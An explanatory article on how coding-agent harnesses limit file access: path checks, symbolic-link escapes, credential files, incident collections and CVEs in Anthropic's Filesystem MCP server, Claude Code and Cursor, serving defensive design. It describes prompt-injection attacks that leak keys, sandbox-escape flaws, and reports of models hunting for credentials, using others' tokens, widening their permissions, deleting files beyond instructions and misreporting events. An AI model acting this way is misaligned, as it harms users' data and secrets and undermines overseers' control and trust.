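# File-access limits for coding agents: allowed directories, path checks and credential blocklists

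## What can a coding agent do with files, and what limits it?

A coding agent is a language model together with a program, called the harness, that lets it read files, edit them and run commands on a developer's computer. Widely used examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and Cursor. The model only produces text. The harness turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and returns the results to the model. A developer starts the agent in a project directory, called the workspace, and expects it to work there. Unless somebody adds a limit, the agent can also access files outside the workspace, because the harness normally runs with all the developer's permissions.

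### A short session

Suppose a developer with the account name dana opens a terminal in /home/dana/shop, starts an agent and asks it to fix a failing test. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the likely steps for nearly the same request: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Reading a file and running the tests are enough to show how the agent works.

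The harness sends dana's request to the model along with a description of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. In this case, the call is to read tests/test_cart.py. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the conversation. Built-in file tools are the read, write, edit and search functions that the harness performs itself in this way.

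Next the model outputs a tool call with a shell command that runs the project's tests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows such a call from Codex, which contains the command and the directory to run it in. The harness appends the command's output to the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. OpenAI says that developers who use its models with their own tools must likewise supply a harness to execute the calls the model proposes.

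The harness can compare the path in the file read with a rule before it opens anything, but for the test run it has only a line of text. The shell starts the test runner, which loads the project's code and its libraries, and any of these can open any file that dana can open. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that a policy on built-in tools therefore does not apply to shell commands. Most agents also need the shell, because the built-in tools cover a fixed set of operations and a project needs its own compilers, test runners and package managers.

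### Paths and links

A path is text that identifies a file to the operating system. An absolute path starts at the top of the file system, as in /home/dana/shop/src/cart.py. A relative path starts from the program's current working directory, so src/cart.py refers to the same file when the program is working in /home/dana/shop. Two dots stand for the parent directory, so from there ../notes.txt refers to /home/dana/notes.txt, which is outside the project. The tilde is shorthand for the user's home directory, here /home/dana, where most programs keep their settings.

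A symbolic link is a file that holds another path, and the operating system redirects any program that opens the link to that path. If the project contains a link named docs that points to /home/dana/private, then docs/plan.txt looks like a project file but is /home/dana/private/plan.txt. Many paths can lead to the same file, so to find out which file a path leads to, a program has to canonicalise it, which means converting it to the file's one absolute path, with dots and links resolved.

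To limit an agent to certain directories, the harness needs a containment check, which tests whether a path lies inside an allowed directory. A check based on the text of the path can give a different answer from one based on the file the path leads to. Reaching an outside file through a path that the containment check accepts is called path traversal. Even a correct result can become outdated if the file behind the path changes after the harness checks it and before the harness opens it. This flaw is called a check-to-use race.

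### Why ordinary file permissions do not separate the agent from its user

Operating systems have long controlled who may open which file. On Linux and macOS, every file has an owner, a group, and flags that set whether the owner, the group and everyone else may read, write or execute it. A private key's flags usually let only its owner read it. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks the flags against the account the program runs under. Windows uses more detailed permission lists, but also decides mainly by account.

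This scheme protects dana from other users of the same computer, but not from programs that she starts herself. Those programs run under her account, as does every program they start in turn. *Your coding agent has your keys*, a developer's blog post, points out that the operating system treats a coding agent, and the shell commands, package managers and test runners it launches, as processes belonging to the user. The agent can therefore read the key that only dana may read. Anthropic likewise describes Claude Code as able to run any command that the user could run.

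A separate account for the agent would restore the distinction, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends one where possible. But a local agent is convenient largely because it shares the developer's account. The developer's compilers, settings and logins are already in place, so the agent can start work at once.

### Credential files

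Those logins are the most valuable thing within reach. A credential file holds a secret that grants access to something else, such as a private key, a password or an API token (a string that a program presents to an online service in place of a password). Developers' machines tend to keep them in predictable places:

- Keys for SSH, the protocol with which developers log in to remote servers and often upload code, lie in ~/.ssh.
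- The command-line tool for Amazon's cloud keeps its keys in ~/.aws/credentials, and other cloud tools have similar files.
- Files named .env hold an application's settings, often including database passwords and API tokens, and usually lie in the project directory itself.
- Package registries, from which developers download libraries and to which they publish their own, issue tokens as well. The JavaScript package manager npm looks for its token in ~/.npmrc, and Python's upload tools look in ~/.pypirc.

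An agent confined perfectly to its workspace can still read .env, because the file is inside the workspace. The agent may also be able to read files in the home directory. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read ~/.ssh and the AWS credentials unless someone adds them to a list of denied paths.

File-access limits do not stop a program from receiving secrets through environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to each process it starts. Developers often store tokens in them. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists this inheritance among the weaknesses of harnesses, because a child process receives cloud keys and model-provider tokens if the harness does not remove them.

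### What reading does and what writing does

When an agent reads a file outside the workspace, it discloses the contents, first to the company that runs the model. The harness puts the contents into the next prompt and sends it to that company's server, unless the developer runs the model locally. Claude Code also saves each message and tool result in a plain-text transcript under the home directory, so any secret the agent reads is then stored in a second place on disk. The disclosure is more serious if the contents reach an attacker. That requires a way out of the machine, usually a network connection, and Anthropic warns that any form of isolation that leaves network access open can still leak whatever the agent can read. The developer can't undo a disclosure and can only revoke the leaked key and issue a new one, if she learns of the leak.

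Writing can destroy data, but outside the workspace its worse effect is that it can make code run later. The home directory has many files that control what other programs do, and NVIDIA gives several examples. The shell executes ~/.zshrc whenever it starts, so a line added there runs the next time dana opens a terminal, outside any limits that applied to the agent. A changed address in ~/.gitconfig can send data to an attacker's server. A counterfeit copy of a common program in ~/.local/bin may run in place of the real one. Security engineers call this persistence because the effect of the write continues after the session ends.

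Some files inside the workspace have the same power. Hooks are commands that a developer configures the harness to run automatically at set points, such as before each tool call. Plaskett (2026), in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, notes that hooks typically run outside the sandbox, so anyone who can write a hooks file and get the agent to load it has escaped the limits. In the products he reviewed, the harness read new hooks only at start-up, so a planted hook would not run until the next session.

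NVIDIA's security team classes a block on writes outside the workspace as mandatory, but a block on reads outside it as only recommended. That ranking makes sense only if the agent is also blocked from connecting to arbitrary sites, another of the team's mandatory controls, because a stolen secret then has few ways out. If the network is open, reading one SSH key can give an attacker entry to every server that accepts it, so there is little reason to treat reads as the lesser problem. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that file and network limits depend on each other, because without network limits a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

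### Three sources of harm

An agent may overstep even when no attacker is involved, because the model misjudges what the task requires or makes a mistake in carrying it out. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of such cases. One agent, asked to find a file in the project, searched the entire home directory. Another, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. A third tried to remove a file named `~` but did not quote or escape the character, so the command deleted the user's home directory. Telling the agent to be careful helps only somewhat, since models sometimes ignore instructions, and in long sessions the harness may drop them when it condenses the conversation to save space.

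In prompt injection, an adversary puts text that the model takes for instructions into material the agent reads, such as a web page, a bug report, a pull request (a proposed change to the code), or a file in a repository that the developer has just downloaded. Norm Hardy described an older form of this problem in 1988. A compiler at his company had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records, which the user had no permission to change. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* applies the idea to harnesses, where an agent uses the authority of the person who installed it to act on whatever remote text it last retrieved.

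Hostile code can do harm even if nothing has misled the model. Dana's agent runs tests that load a library in which somebody has planted code. Zhong and colleagues sketch a similar case, in which an ordinary build command runs a malicious dependency that reads the user's SSH key and alters the shell's settings. The approval prompt shows only the harmless-looking build command that the agent is about to run. Developers already faced this danger whenever they installed a package, but agents make it more frequent because they install packages and run code quickly, often with nobody watching. A prompt injection can also steer an agent toward a hostile package.

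Which limits can work depends on the source of the harm. A refusal from the harness may be enough to stop a model that has strayed from its task, but a model that is still trying to finish its task may try another way to reach the same file. Checking tool calls does not stop hostile code that runs inside an approved call. Once the harness has approved a test run, for example, it neither monitors nor controls which files the test run opens.

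### Four kinds of limit

Plaskett writes that the harness is responsible for stopping any dangerous tool call the model emits. Harnesses do this in four main ways, often in combination.

Allowed directories form an allowlist: the agent may use what is listed, and access to anything else is refused or needs the user's approval. Mistral's agent Vibe Code, for example, asks the user before a tool reads, writes or runs a command outside the working directory and any directories the user has added, unless the user has turned on automatic approval for every call. This protection depends on the containment check, which determines whether a path is inside an allowed directory.

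Permission rules are settings that the harness uses to allow a tool call, deny it or ask the user. An annotated settings file in course slides from UT Austin lets Claude Code read and search freely, makes it ask before uploading code, and denies it any read in ~/.ssh. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. The documentation also stresses that the harness, not the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in the prompt changes what the model attempts but not what the harness permits.

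An operating-system sandbox limits what a process and all its children can do, and the operating system enforces those limits regardless of the command's text. It can therefore constrain a test runner whose behaviour the harness cannot determine in advance. Sandboxes often cover only some of an agent's tools. In Claude Code and Codex, they apply to shell commands but not to built-in file tools or add-on tools from outside programs.

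A blocklist denies the agent access to specific files and directories, typically ones such as .env and ~/.ssh, and permits everything else. It is easy to write and rarely gets in the way of work, but it protects only the files its author thought of.

These categories overlap because "allowlist" and "blocklist" describe what a limit contains, while "permission rule" and "sandbox" describe what enforces it. For example, the rule that denies reads in ~/.ssh is a blocklist entry enforced by the harness, but a sandbox could enforce the same entry at a lower level.

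Where a rule is set to "ask", the user is a further safeguard, but a weak one, because people who see dozens of prompts an hour stop reading them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. The company reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84 percent in its own use, though this figure measures convenience more directly than safety.

Suppose Dana denies the agent all reads of .env in her project. Claude Code then refuses to read the file with its built-in tool or to run common shell commands that display it by name. According to Anthropic, the rule alone does not stop a script that opens the file itself, and Dana's tests may well do so because they need the database password. A sandbox that blocks every process from reading .env would stop the script, but it would also break the tests. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines this conflict in a research code where the compiler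 has to read files that the agent must not see. The routes that no check covered included running a permitted build step whose recipe reads the protected file, and running the compiler in a mode that prints its input instead of compiling it.

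## How often do coding agents touch files they should not?

Public complaints, security tests and one developer's monitoring of its own models all show coding agents reading, changing or deleting files that somebody wanted left alone, but none of them shows how often this happens in ordinary use. Estimating a rate would require a large sample of everyday sessions, a record of every file the agents opened, and a way to decide which accesses were wrong. People disagree on what counts as wrong, which can mean accessing a file outside the workspace, breaking a rule, or accessing a file the user didn't want the model to see.

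### A collection of 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

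The collection covers thirteen harnesses, with the most reports for Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). These counts don't show which products are safer, because a product will attract more complaints if it has more users or if its users report bugs on GitHub, where the researchers found most of their material.

The team sorted the 290 reports by what each one established: 158 were "incidents" with confirmed harm, 49 were exploits in which somebody demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 described a weakness without any demonstrated effect. To label the causes and kinds of harm, the researchers first read 100 reports themselves and settled on definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own for the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

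The figures on harm cover the 207 incidents and exploits, except reports where the relevant detail was unknown. Writes account for 44 percent, deletions for 39 percent and leaked secrets for 17 percent, which means at most about 80 deletions and 35 leaks. The harm reached outside the project in 42 percent of cases: system files in 15 percent, the user's own files in 14 percent and secrets in 13 percent. Zhong and colleagues do not separately count reads outside the working directory or give a total for credential files. The closest figure to such a total is the share of leaked secrets, which mixes accidents with attacks that security researchers staged.

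Collections of incident reports probably undercount reads, because a read leaves the file unchanged and is harder to notice than a deletion. Among the reports that show whether the user noticed the harm, 83 percent of users noticed at once and 8 percent remained unaware. The cases in that 8 percent were reported by security researchers and typically involved silent theft of credentials. Users also can't rely on the agent to tell them about the harm. Among the reports that record the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of cases and gave a false account of events in 11 percent.

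### Reads and deletions in the reports

A Codex user wanted to fix a failing end-to-end test, which runs a whole application as its users would. While exploring the project, the agent opened the .env file with its built-in read tool, without asking. Codex allows this because its built-in tools can work freely inside the project. The agent may have had a reason to read the file, since such tests often depend on settings in .env. The user still asked on a Codex forum on Reddit how to prevent it.

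A Cursor agent asked to fix compilation errors searched the user's home directory. Claude Code displayed the full contents of three credential files, including ~/.npmrc, in a conversation, exposing at least eight API tokens and passwords. Two Codex users complained that it read files outside the working directory, in one case in ~/.ssh, although its documentation had led them to expect that it would be blocked or ask for approval. Even a few such complaints are informative, because if the documented limit is missing, it is missing for everyone who runs that version with the same settings.

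A user of the Codex app for Windows lost more than 370 GB of files outside the project directory after giving the agent full access, and at least eight others described the same thing. A Cursor agent wiped more than 350 GB from a user's D: drive through a command with faulty quotation marks, even though the user had turned on one setting meant to protect files from deletion and another meant to protect files outside the project.

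Written instructions did not reliably help either. Another Codex user's AGENTS.md file, which holds standing instructions for the agent, restricted deletion to the project directory. Over two days the agent, running in a mode that approves actions automatically, deleted personal photos from a folder on the D: drive. (Zhong and colleagues also cite this report as an example of an agent deleting writable project files, so the photo folder's relation to the project is not entirely clear.) In 56 of the 290 reports, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38, and in 28 the harness had already dropped the instruction from the conversation; some reports involve both.

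Relatively few reports involved attackers. Prompt injection was a cause in 21 reports, while in 50 the model understood the task but did more than the user had asked. Harness failures contributed to 218. In 77 reports, shell commands could bypass limits that applied only to the built-in tools. A Cursor user tested six models on files that the product's ignore list should have protected and found that five of them resorted to shell commands.

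Self-selected reports like these prove that such events happen and show what forms they take. They cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without trouble or how many bad ones went unreported. Zhong and colleagues note that coding agents have millions of users, but dividing 158 incidents by that number would produce a tiny and meaningless figure, since hardly anyone who loses a file writes a public bug report. The percentages also describe only what people chose to report, and a lost photo collection is more likely to make someone write a post than an unwanted read of .env.

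### Tests of a file system that holds changes for review

Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent's commands and the real files. It sends every write and deletion to a holding area, where the agent sees the files as if they had changed, but the originals stay untouched until the user accepts the changes. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can undo those changes. Undoing does not help with reads, so YoloFS checks them in advance against rules for each path. If the rule is "ask", it pauses the program until the user decides. The same rule applies whichever command tries to open the path.

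The researchers tested this on 11 tasks. Each asked for a routine job, such as cleaning up build files or running a linter (a program that checks code for mistakes), in a project of 10 to 41 lines. The command for the job also did hidden damage, such as deleting source files. The agent could have discovered this in some tasks by reading one short script, but in others the command was a compiled program with no source code to read. The researchers used another 112 routine tasks to measure how often each agent interrupted the user. Each was a single operation, such as reading or copying a file, on a path inside the project, outside it or through a symbolic link.

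| Agent | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Routine tasks completed | Interruptions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | agent undid the damage in 8; 3 left for the user to reject | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

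Codex's result in the first column is less reassuring than it looks, because a user could easily have let the commands run. The sandbox blocked them, but Codex then asked for permission to run them outside the sandbox, and its request showed the commands but not the damage they would do.

YoloFS sends every write to a holding area, so the real files survived all 11 tasks. Claude Code recognised the damage in eight of them without being prompted to look for it. In the other three, it mistook the changes for part of the task. In one of these, a setup script had overwritten a configuration file and .env with default values for production, and the agent judged this normal for an installation. The user could still have rejected the change, but only by reading the list of changes and noticing the problem.

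These tests provide little evidence about access to secrets. In the routine tasks, a script approved every request in place of the user, so the last column shows how often the agents would interrupt a person, not whether that person would refuse to let them read an SSH key. YoloFS asked about paths outside the project but not inside it, so the Codex agent that opened .env would also have opened it under YoloFS unless the user had added a rule for that file. The damage in 10 of 11 tasks is also not a failure rate for Claude Code in daily use, because the researchers designed every command in the set to be destructive.

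### Attacks on eight agents

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, examined eight widely used coding agents from an attacker's perspective. Four were extensions for the VS Code editor, and four had their own editors. The researchers withheld the products' names because they were still reporting the flaws to the vendors. To see how each agent worked, they intercepted the messages between agent and model, sent prompts designed to trigger each type of tool, and studied the source code or, if it was unavailable, reverse-engineered the program.

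They assumed two kinds of attacker. One controls files in the workspace, for instance through a third-party component. The other can only place text on a web page or in a bug report and wait for the agent to retrieve it. To test the file tools, they checked whether an agent would read or write files inside and outside the workspace without asking the user, and whether it would overwrite configuration files.

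Seven of the eight agents had built-in file tools, and the eighth used the terminal instead. Three of the seven read files outside the workspace without approval, and one of those also wrote there. Six of the seven mishandled symbolic links that led out of the workspace. Lee and colleagues list 15 security issues, several of which do limited harm alone but can be combined. In one demonstration, text in a bug report made an agent read an API key from a shell settings file in the home directory, then leak it through a feature that loads images from the web. By combining flaws, the researchers ran commands of their choice on five of the eight agents and extracted files from anywhere on the computer on four, all without any action or approval by the user.

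Five out of eight is the proportion of products, not of attempts. Lee and colleagues do not report how many tries it took before the model followed the planted text, so their results include no per-attempt success rate. Even if they did, that rate would apply only to the attacks they chose and the versions they tested in 2025. It would also cover only cases where hostile text had already reached the agent, not how often that happens to an ordinary developer. Such a test can, however, show that a limit is absent, which complaints cannot. If an agent reads files outside the workspace without asking during a test, it will do the same for anyone with the same settings.

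The vendors did not always agree that there was a fault. Two of the flaws received numbers in the public CVE register of vulnerabilities. Lee and colleagues left other findings off their list of 15 because the vendors considered the behaviour intended, largely because the attack depends on the user starting the task. The list includes reads outside the workspace for only one of the three agents that allowed them. A count of files that agents "should not" touch would therefore depend on whether the user or the vendor decided what was off limits.

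### Credentials that models found and used

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety test results. Several of Anthropic's cards from 2026 discuss a problem that neither study measures, in which a model comes across a credential that nobody gave it for the task and uses it.

The most serious account concerns early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card, as quoted by a reader in the Hacker News discussion *System Card*, says these versions searched for credentials through a part of Linux that exposes details of running programs. They also tried to get around sandboxes and widen their own permissions. In several cases they reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including credentials for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API. A blocklist of credential files might not have helped, because the models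 searched running programs as well as the usual places on disk.

Two cases from Anthropic's internal testing of Claude Opus 4.6 involved no attacker. Claudius Papirus, a video commentator, reports them second-hand in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*. In the first, somebody asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched the system, found another person's access token and used it without asking. In the second, the model needed information from an internal knowledge base but had no tool for reaching it. It found a token for Slack, a workplace chat service, and used it to message an automated account there. In both cases, the model lacked the access it needed and could read a file or setting that supplied it.

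Anthropic looks for this kind of behaviour with an automated audit, in which one model invents situations, plays the user and simulates the tools, while another grades what the model under test does. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran about 2,400 of these investigations from roughly 770 scenarios. It warns that this is far smaller than a full deployment and is bound to miss some very rare failures. The scores also average severity and frequency, so a rare but serious act can score the same as a frequent, trivial one. The scores are suited to comparing successive models. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 takes substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. It says the later Mythos 5 still sometimes takes them.

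Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, provides the closest thing to a rate from real work. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found occasional attempts to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests), and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. Together these occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, about the same as for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases and had no independent goal.

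A coding session can involve hundreds of calls to the model. If a completion is a single response and a session contains 200 of them, a rate just below one in 10,000 could mean circumvention attempts in up to 2 percent of sessions. The true share could be much lower, since 0.01 percent is only an upper bound and several attempts may fall in the same session. It could also be higher, because monitoring may miss some attempts. The figure describes one company's models used by its own staff, who may set tasks and permissions differently from other developers. It also doesn't measure file access. An agent that opens an unprotected .env file doesn't circumvent a restriction, so the figure would not include it.

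## How does a program decide whether a path is inside an allowed directory?

A containment check turns both the requested path and the allowed directory into canonical form, then compares the two one directory name at a time. Small mistakes in this procedure, including in software from Anthropic and Cursor, have let agents read and write files all over the disk.

### The steps

Suppose a harness may open files only in /work/app, and the model asks for one. A sound check has five steps:

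1. Expand the home directory. The shell normally replaces the tilde, so a harness that opens files itself has to do the same, and has to do it before the check. Otherwise the check may treat ~/notes as a folder oddly named ~ inside the workspace, while a later part of the program opens /home/dana/notes.
2. Make the path absolute. If the agent is working in /work/app, src/main.py becomes /work/app/src/main.py.
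3. Resolve dots and links against the disk. The operating system looks up each name in turn, follows any links, and returns the file's one absolute path.
4. Compare components, which are the names between the slashes. /work/app has two, work and app. A path is inside it if the path's own first two components are the same.
5. Open the path that step 3 produced, rather than the text that the model supplied.

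The Python function safe_join in Model Context Protocol's *path_security* resolves the allowed directory, joins the requested path to it, resolves the result, and tests whether that lies within the directory. (Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard that lets models use tools from outside programs.) The function refuses absolute paths because when Python joins /data and /etc/passwd, it silently drops /data and returns /etc/passwd. A harness that has to accept absolute paths can skip the join and resolve them directly. According to the documentation, the result holds only at the moment of the check, so a check-to-use race is still possible.

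The harness needs to resolve the allowed directory as well as the requested path. On macOS, for example, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp. If a developer allows /tmp/project and the harness resolves only the requested paths, files in the project will have paths that start with /private/tmp/project, and the harness will refuse access to all of them. This error is at least safe, and the developer will notice it immediately.

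### Editing text and consulting the disk

Programs can simplify a path in two ways that are easy to confuse. Text-only normalisation removes single dots and doubled slashes, and removes each `..` along with the name before it, so `/work/app/../secrets/key` becomes `/work/secrets/key`. It doesn't read the disk, so it can't detect links. Resolution against the disk looks up every name and replaces each link with the path stored in it.

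Text-only normalisation and the operating system can resolve `..` differently. Suppose `/work/app/docs` is a symbolic link to `/srv/manuals`. Text-only normalisation turns `/work/app/docs/../key` into `/work/app/key`, which is inside the workspace. Linux and macOS follow the link before going up one level, so a program that opens the original path gets `/srv/key`, which is outside the workspace.

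The name "resolve" adds to the confusion because it means different things in different languages. In JavaScript, path.resolve only edits text, and a programmer has to call fs.realpath to follow links. In Python, the resolve method of a path object does follow links. According to the security company Miggo, a file server called fast-filesystem-mcp canonicalised paths with path.resolve, which let links lead out of its allowed directories. Amolith and Shelley describe the same mistake in another project in *Guard against symlink escape in workspace sandboxing*. They fixed it by keeping the text check as a quick first test and adding a second check on the resolved paths.

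### Three paths and three tests

If /work/app is allowed, the simplest test checks whether the requested path, exactly as written, starts with the characters "/work/app". A better version normalises the path first. A component test also normalises the path, but then compares whole names instead of characters. None of the three tests in the table accesses the disk.

| Requested path | Raw prefix test | Normalised prefix test | Component test |
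|---|---|---|---|
| /work/app/src/main.py | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| /work/app/../secrets/key | accepts, wrongly | refuses | refuses |
| /work/app-old/key | accepts, wrongly | accepts, wrongly | refuses |

If the allowed directory is /work/app, a raw prefix test accepts /work/app/../secrets/key because it compares only the first nine characters, which come before the two dots. Normalisation turns this path into its real location, /work/secrets/key, which the test rejects. But normalisation doesn't change /work/app-old/key, so the test still accepts it, even though its second component is app-old, not app. Developers often create directories with names like app-old, app-backup or app2 when they copy a project before changing it.

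The component test still requires a normalised path. If it ran on the unnormalised path /work/app/../secrets/key, it would match the first two components, work and app, and accept the path. If /work/app contained a link to /work/secrets/key, all three tests would accept the link because its own path is inside the allowed directory.

Some programs refuse any path that contains two dots in a row, which is too strict because a file may have a name such as 1.0..2.0. The MCP library has a more careful text check for programs that don't know the allowed directory. It keeps a counter as it reads the path's components, adding one for each ordinary name and subtracting one for each component that is just two dots. If the counter falls below zero, the path leads above its starting point. The path a/../b passes, with counts of one, zero and one, while a/../../b fails at its third component. The documentation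 recommends safe_join wherever the directory is known, because the counter doesn't catch links or absolute paths.

### Two flaws in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol. The agent's harness passes the model's tool calls to the server, which carries them out and returns the results. Anthropic's Filesystem server offers tools to read, write and list files. The user names the allowed directories when starting the server, which is supposed to refuse access to anything outside them. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex don't cover tools from MCP servers, so the server's own check may be the only thing that keeps the file tools inside the allowed directories.

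*EscapeRoute* (Beber, 2025) reports two flaws in that check. One of them, CVE-2025-53110, is the prefix error from the last row of the table. The server made the path absolute and normalised it, then tested whether the resulting string started with the path of an allowed directory. An agent limited to /work/app could therefore list, read and write files in /work/app-old.

CVE-2025-53109 concerns links. The server did resolve them against the disk, and it did notice when one led outside, but a mistake in its error handling cancelled the refusal. In simplified form, the check worked like this:

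```
validate(requested):
    path = normalise(make_absolute(requested))
    if path does not start with allowed: refuse

    try:
        real = resolve_on_disk(path)
        if real does not start with allowed: raise an error
        return real
    on any error:
        parent = resolve_on_disk(parent_directory(path))
        if parent does not start with allowed: refuse
        return path
```

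The last block was meant for new files. The server could not resolve the path of a file that did not exist yet, so it checked the directory that would hold the file. But the block caught every error, including the one the server raised to refuse a link.

Suppose /work/app/notes is a link to /work/secrets/key. The path starts with /work/app, so it passes the first test. The server then resolves the link to /work/secrets/key, which is outside /work/app, and raises an error. The error handler checks the link's parent directory, /work/app, which is allowed, so the function returns /work/app/notes. The server opens that path, and the operating system follows the link to the key.

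The parent check stopped some links. If /work/app/docs were a link to the directory /work/secrets, a request for /work/app/docs/key would fail, because its parent resolves to /work/secrets. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed a link in the last position of the path, such as a link directly to the file. An attacker who could create links could arrange this without much difficulty. In Beber's demonstration, a less privileged user of the same computer created the link, and the server followed it on behalf of a more privileged user.

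Beber combined the two flaws by placing the link in a neighbouring directory with a matching prefix. The link flaw also worked on its own if the link was in the allowed directory, so fixing the prefix test alone would not have been enough. With access to the whole disk, Beber had the server write a settings file that made macOS start a program at the next login. The program was only the calculator, but it ran outside the server, so none of the server's limits applied to it.

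During the tests, Claude used a directory, then compared it with the server's list of allowed directories, found that it wasn't listed, and remarked that this might be a security vulnerability. A model that notices such a discrepancy afterward may help a researcher, but it can't replace a check that runs before the file is opened.

Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a patch on 1 July. OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, lists separate code changes for the two repairs in its entries *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53109* (2025). Published severity ratings are a poor guide here because OSV and GitLab use different versions of the scoring system. OSV rates the link flaw 7.3 out of 10, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) rates it 9.6.

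### The repair

To correct the prefix error, the program checks whether the path equals the directory or starts with the directory followed by a slash. The path /work/app-old/key fails this check for /work/app because it does not start with "/work/app/". A comment in the code of mark3labs' *Filesystem MCP Server*, an independent server, explains the added slash with a similar pair of names, /tmp/foo and /tmp/foobar.

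The program must add the slash itself when it compares paths. Functions such as `path.resolve` remove a trailing slash, even if the user wrote `/work/app/` in the settings. The root directory is a special case because adding a slash to its path, `/`, would produce `//`, a prefix that no normal path has. Code for another file server on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, handles this case separately and, on Windows, also checks that both paths are on the same drive.

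For the link flaw, the refusal has to move out of the reach of the error handler:

```
inside(path, directory):
    return path equals directory
        or path starts with directory + "/"

validate(requested):
    path = make_absolute(expand_home(requested))
    try:
        real = resolve_on_disk(path)
    on error "does not exist":
        real = resolve_missing(path)
    on any other error:
        refuse
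    if not inside(real, resolve_on_disk(allowed)): refuse
    return real
```

Every route to a file now goes through the same final comparison, and the function returns only resolved paths. A Windows version would use backslashes, and the `inside` function would need a separate line for the root directory. The difficult part is `resolve_missing`, which must work out where a file would go before the file exists.

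### The same prefix error in Claude Code

*InversePrompt* describes how Beber, after finding the flaws in the Filesystem server, looked for them in Claude Code, which was then a research preview. Beber reasoned that the same company, and perhaps the same developers, had built both. Claude Code's source was not public, so Beber converted the program back into readable code with Claude's help. A single line decided whether a file was in the working directory. It normalised both paths and tested whether the file's path started with the directory's.

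Claude Code had the same error as the Filesystem server. It was supposed to ask the user before opening a file outside the working directory, but it read files without asking in neighbouring directories whose names began with the working directory's name. OSV's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025) attributes this to matching path prefixes instead of comparing canonical paths. An attacker needed such a directory to exist, or a way to create one, and had to get text into the model's context, for instance through prompt injection. If such a directory existed, an agent could also stray into it by mistake, without an attacker. Anthropic fixed the error in version 0.2.111 and has since forced users of old versions to update.

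Plaskett also found such repetition across companies, and attributes it to similar design choices. The mistake of using a prefix test is easy to repeat because the test gives the right answer in almost every case a programmer is likely to try. It accepts files in the project, and it refuses /etc/passwd and /home/dana/.ssh. The error shows up only when somebody tries a neighbouring directory whose name begins with the project directory's name.

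### Files that do not exist yet

Coding agents often create new files, but a program can't look up the real path of a file that doesn't exist yet. JavaScript's fs.realpath reports an error in this case. If the harness denied access whenever it got this error, the agent couldn't create any files, so programmers add a fallback. The danger is that the fallback uses the path as written, without resolving symbolic links.

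Cursor made this mistake in the tool its agent uses to write files. According to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), versions before 3.0 canonicalised the target path to confirm that it was inside the workspace. If canonicalisation failed, the tool wrote to the original path without asking the user. An agent could cause this failure with a link in the workspace that pointed to a file outside it, if the file did not exist or the agent removed permission to read the path. A program may still be able to write to a path it can't read.

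In both cases the original path looked harmless, and the operating system followed the link when Cursor wrote the file. The record rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, partly because the agent could replace the helper program that Cursor uses to sandbox commands and then run commands without the sandbox. The user only had to give the agent an ordinary task.

If a path can't be resolved, checking its parent directory is better than using the path as written, provided that the program does this only for missing files. The Go code in Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server* checks the parent if the error is that the path does not exist, and stops for any other error. This avoids the mistake behind CVE-2025-53109, where the server's own refusal triggered the parent check. It would also stop if missing permissions prevented the path from being resolved.

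If the agent wants to create several levels of new directories, the parent may not exist either. Amolith and Shelley walk up the path to the nearest existing ancestor and resolve that. For /work/app/new/deep/file.txt, the nearest one may be /work/app. If its resolved path is inside the allowed directory, so are the new directories below it, because a name that does not exist can't be a link.

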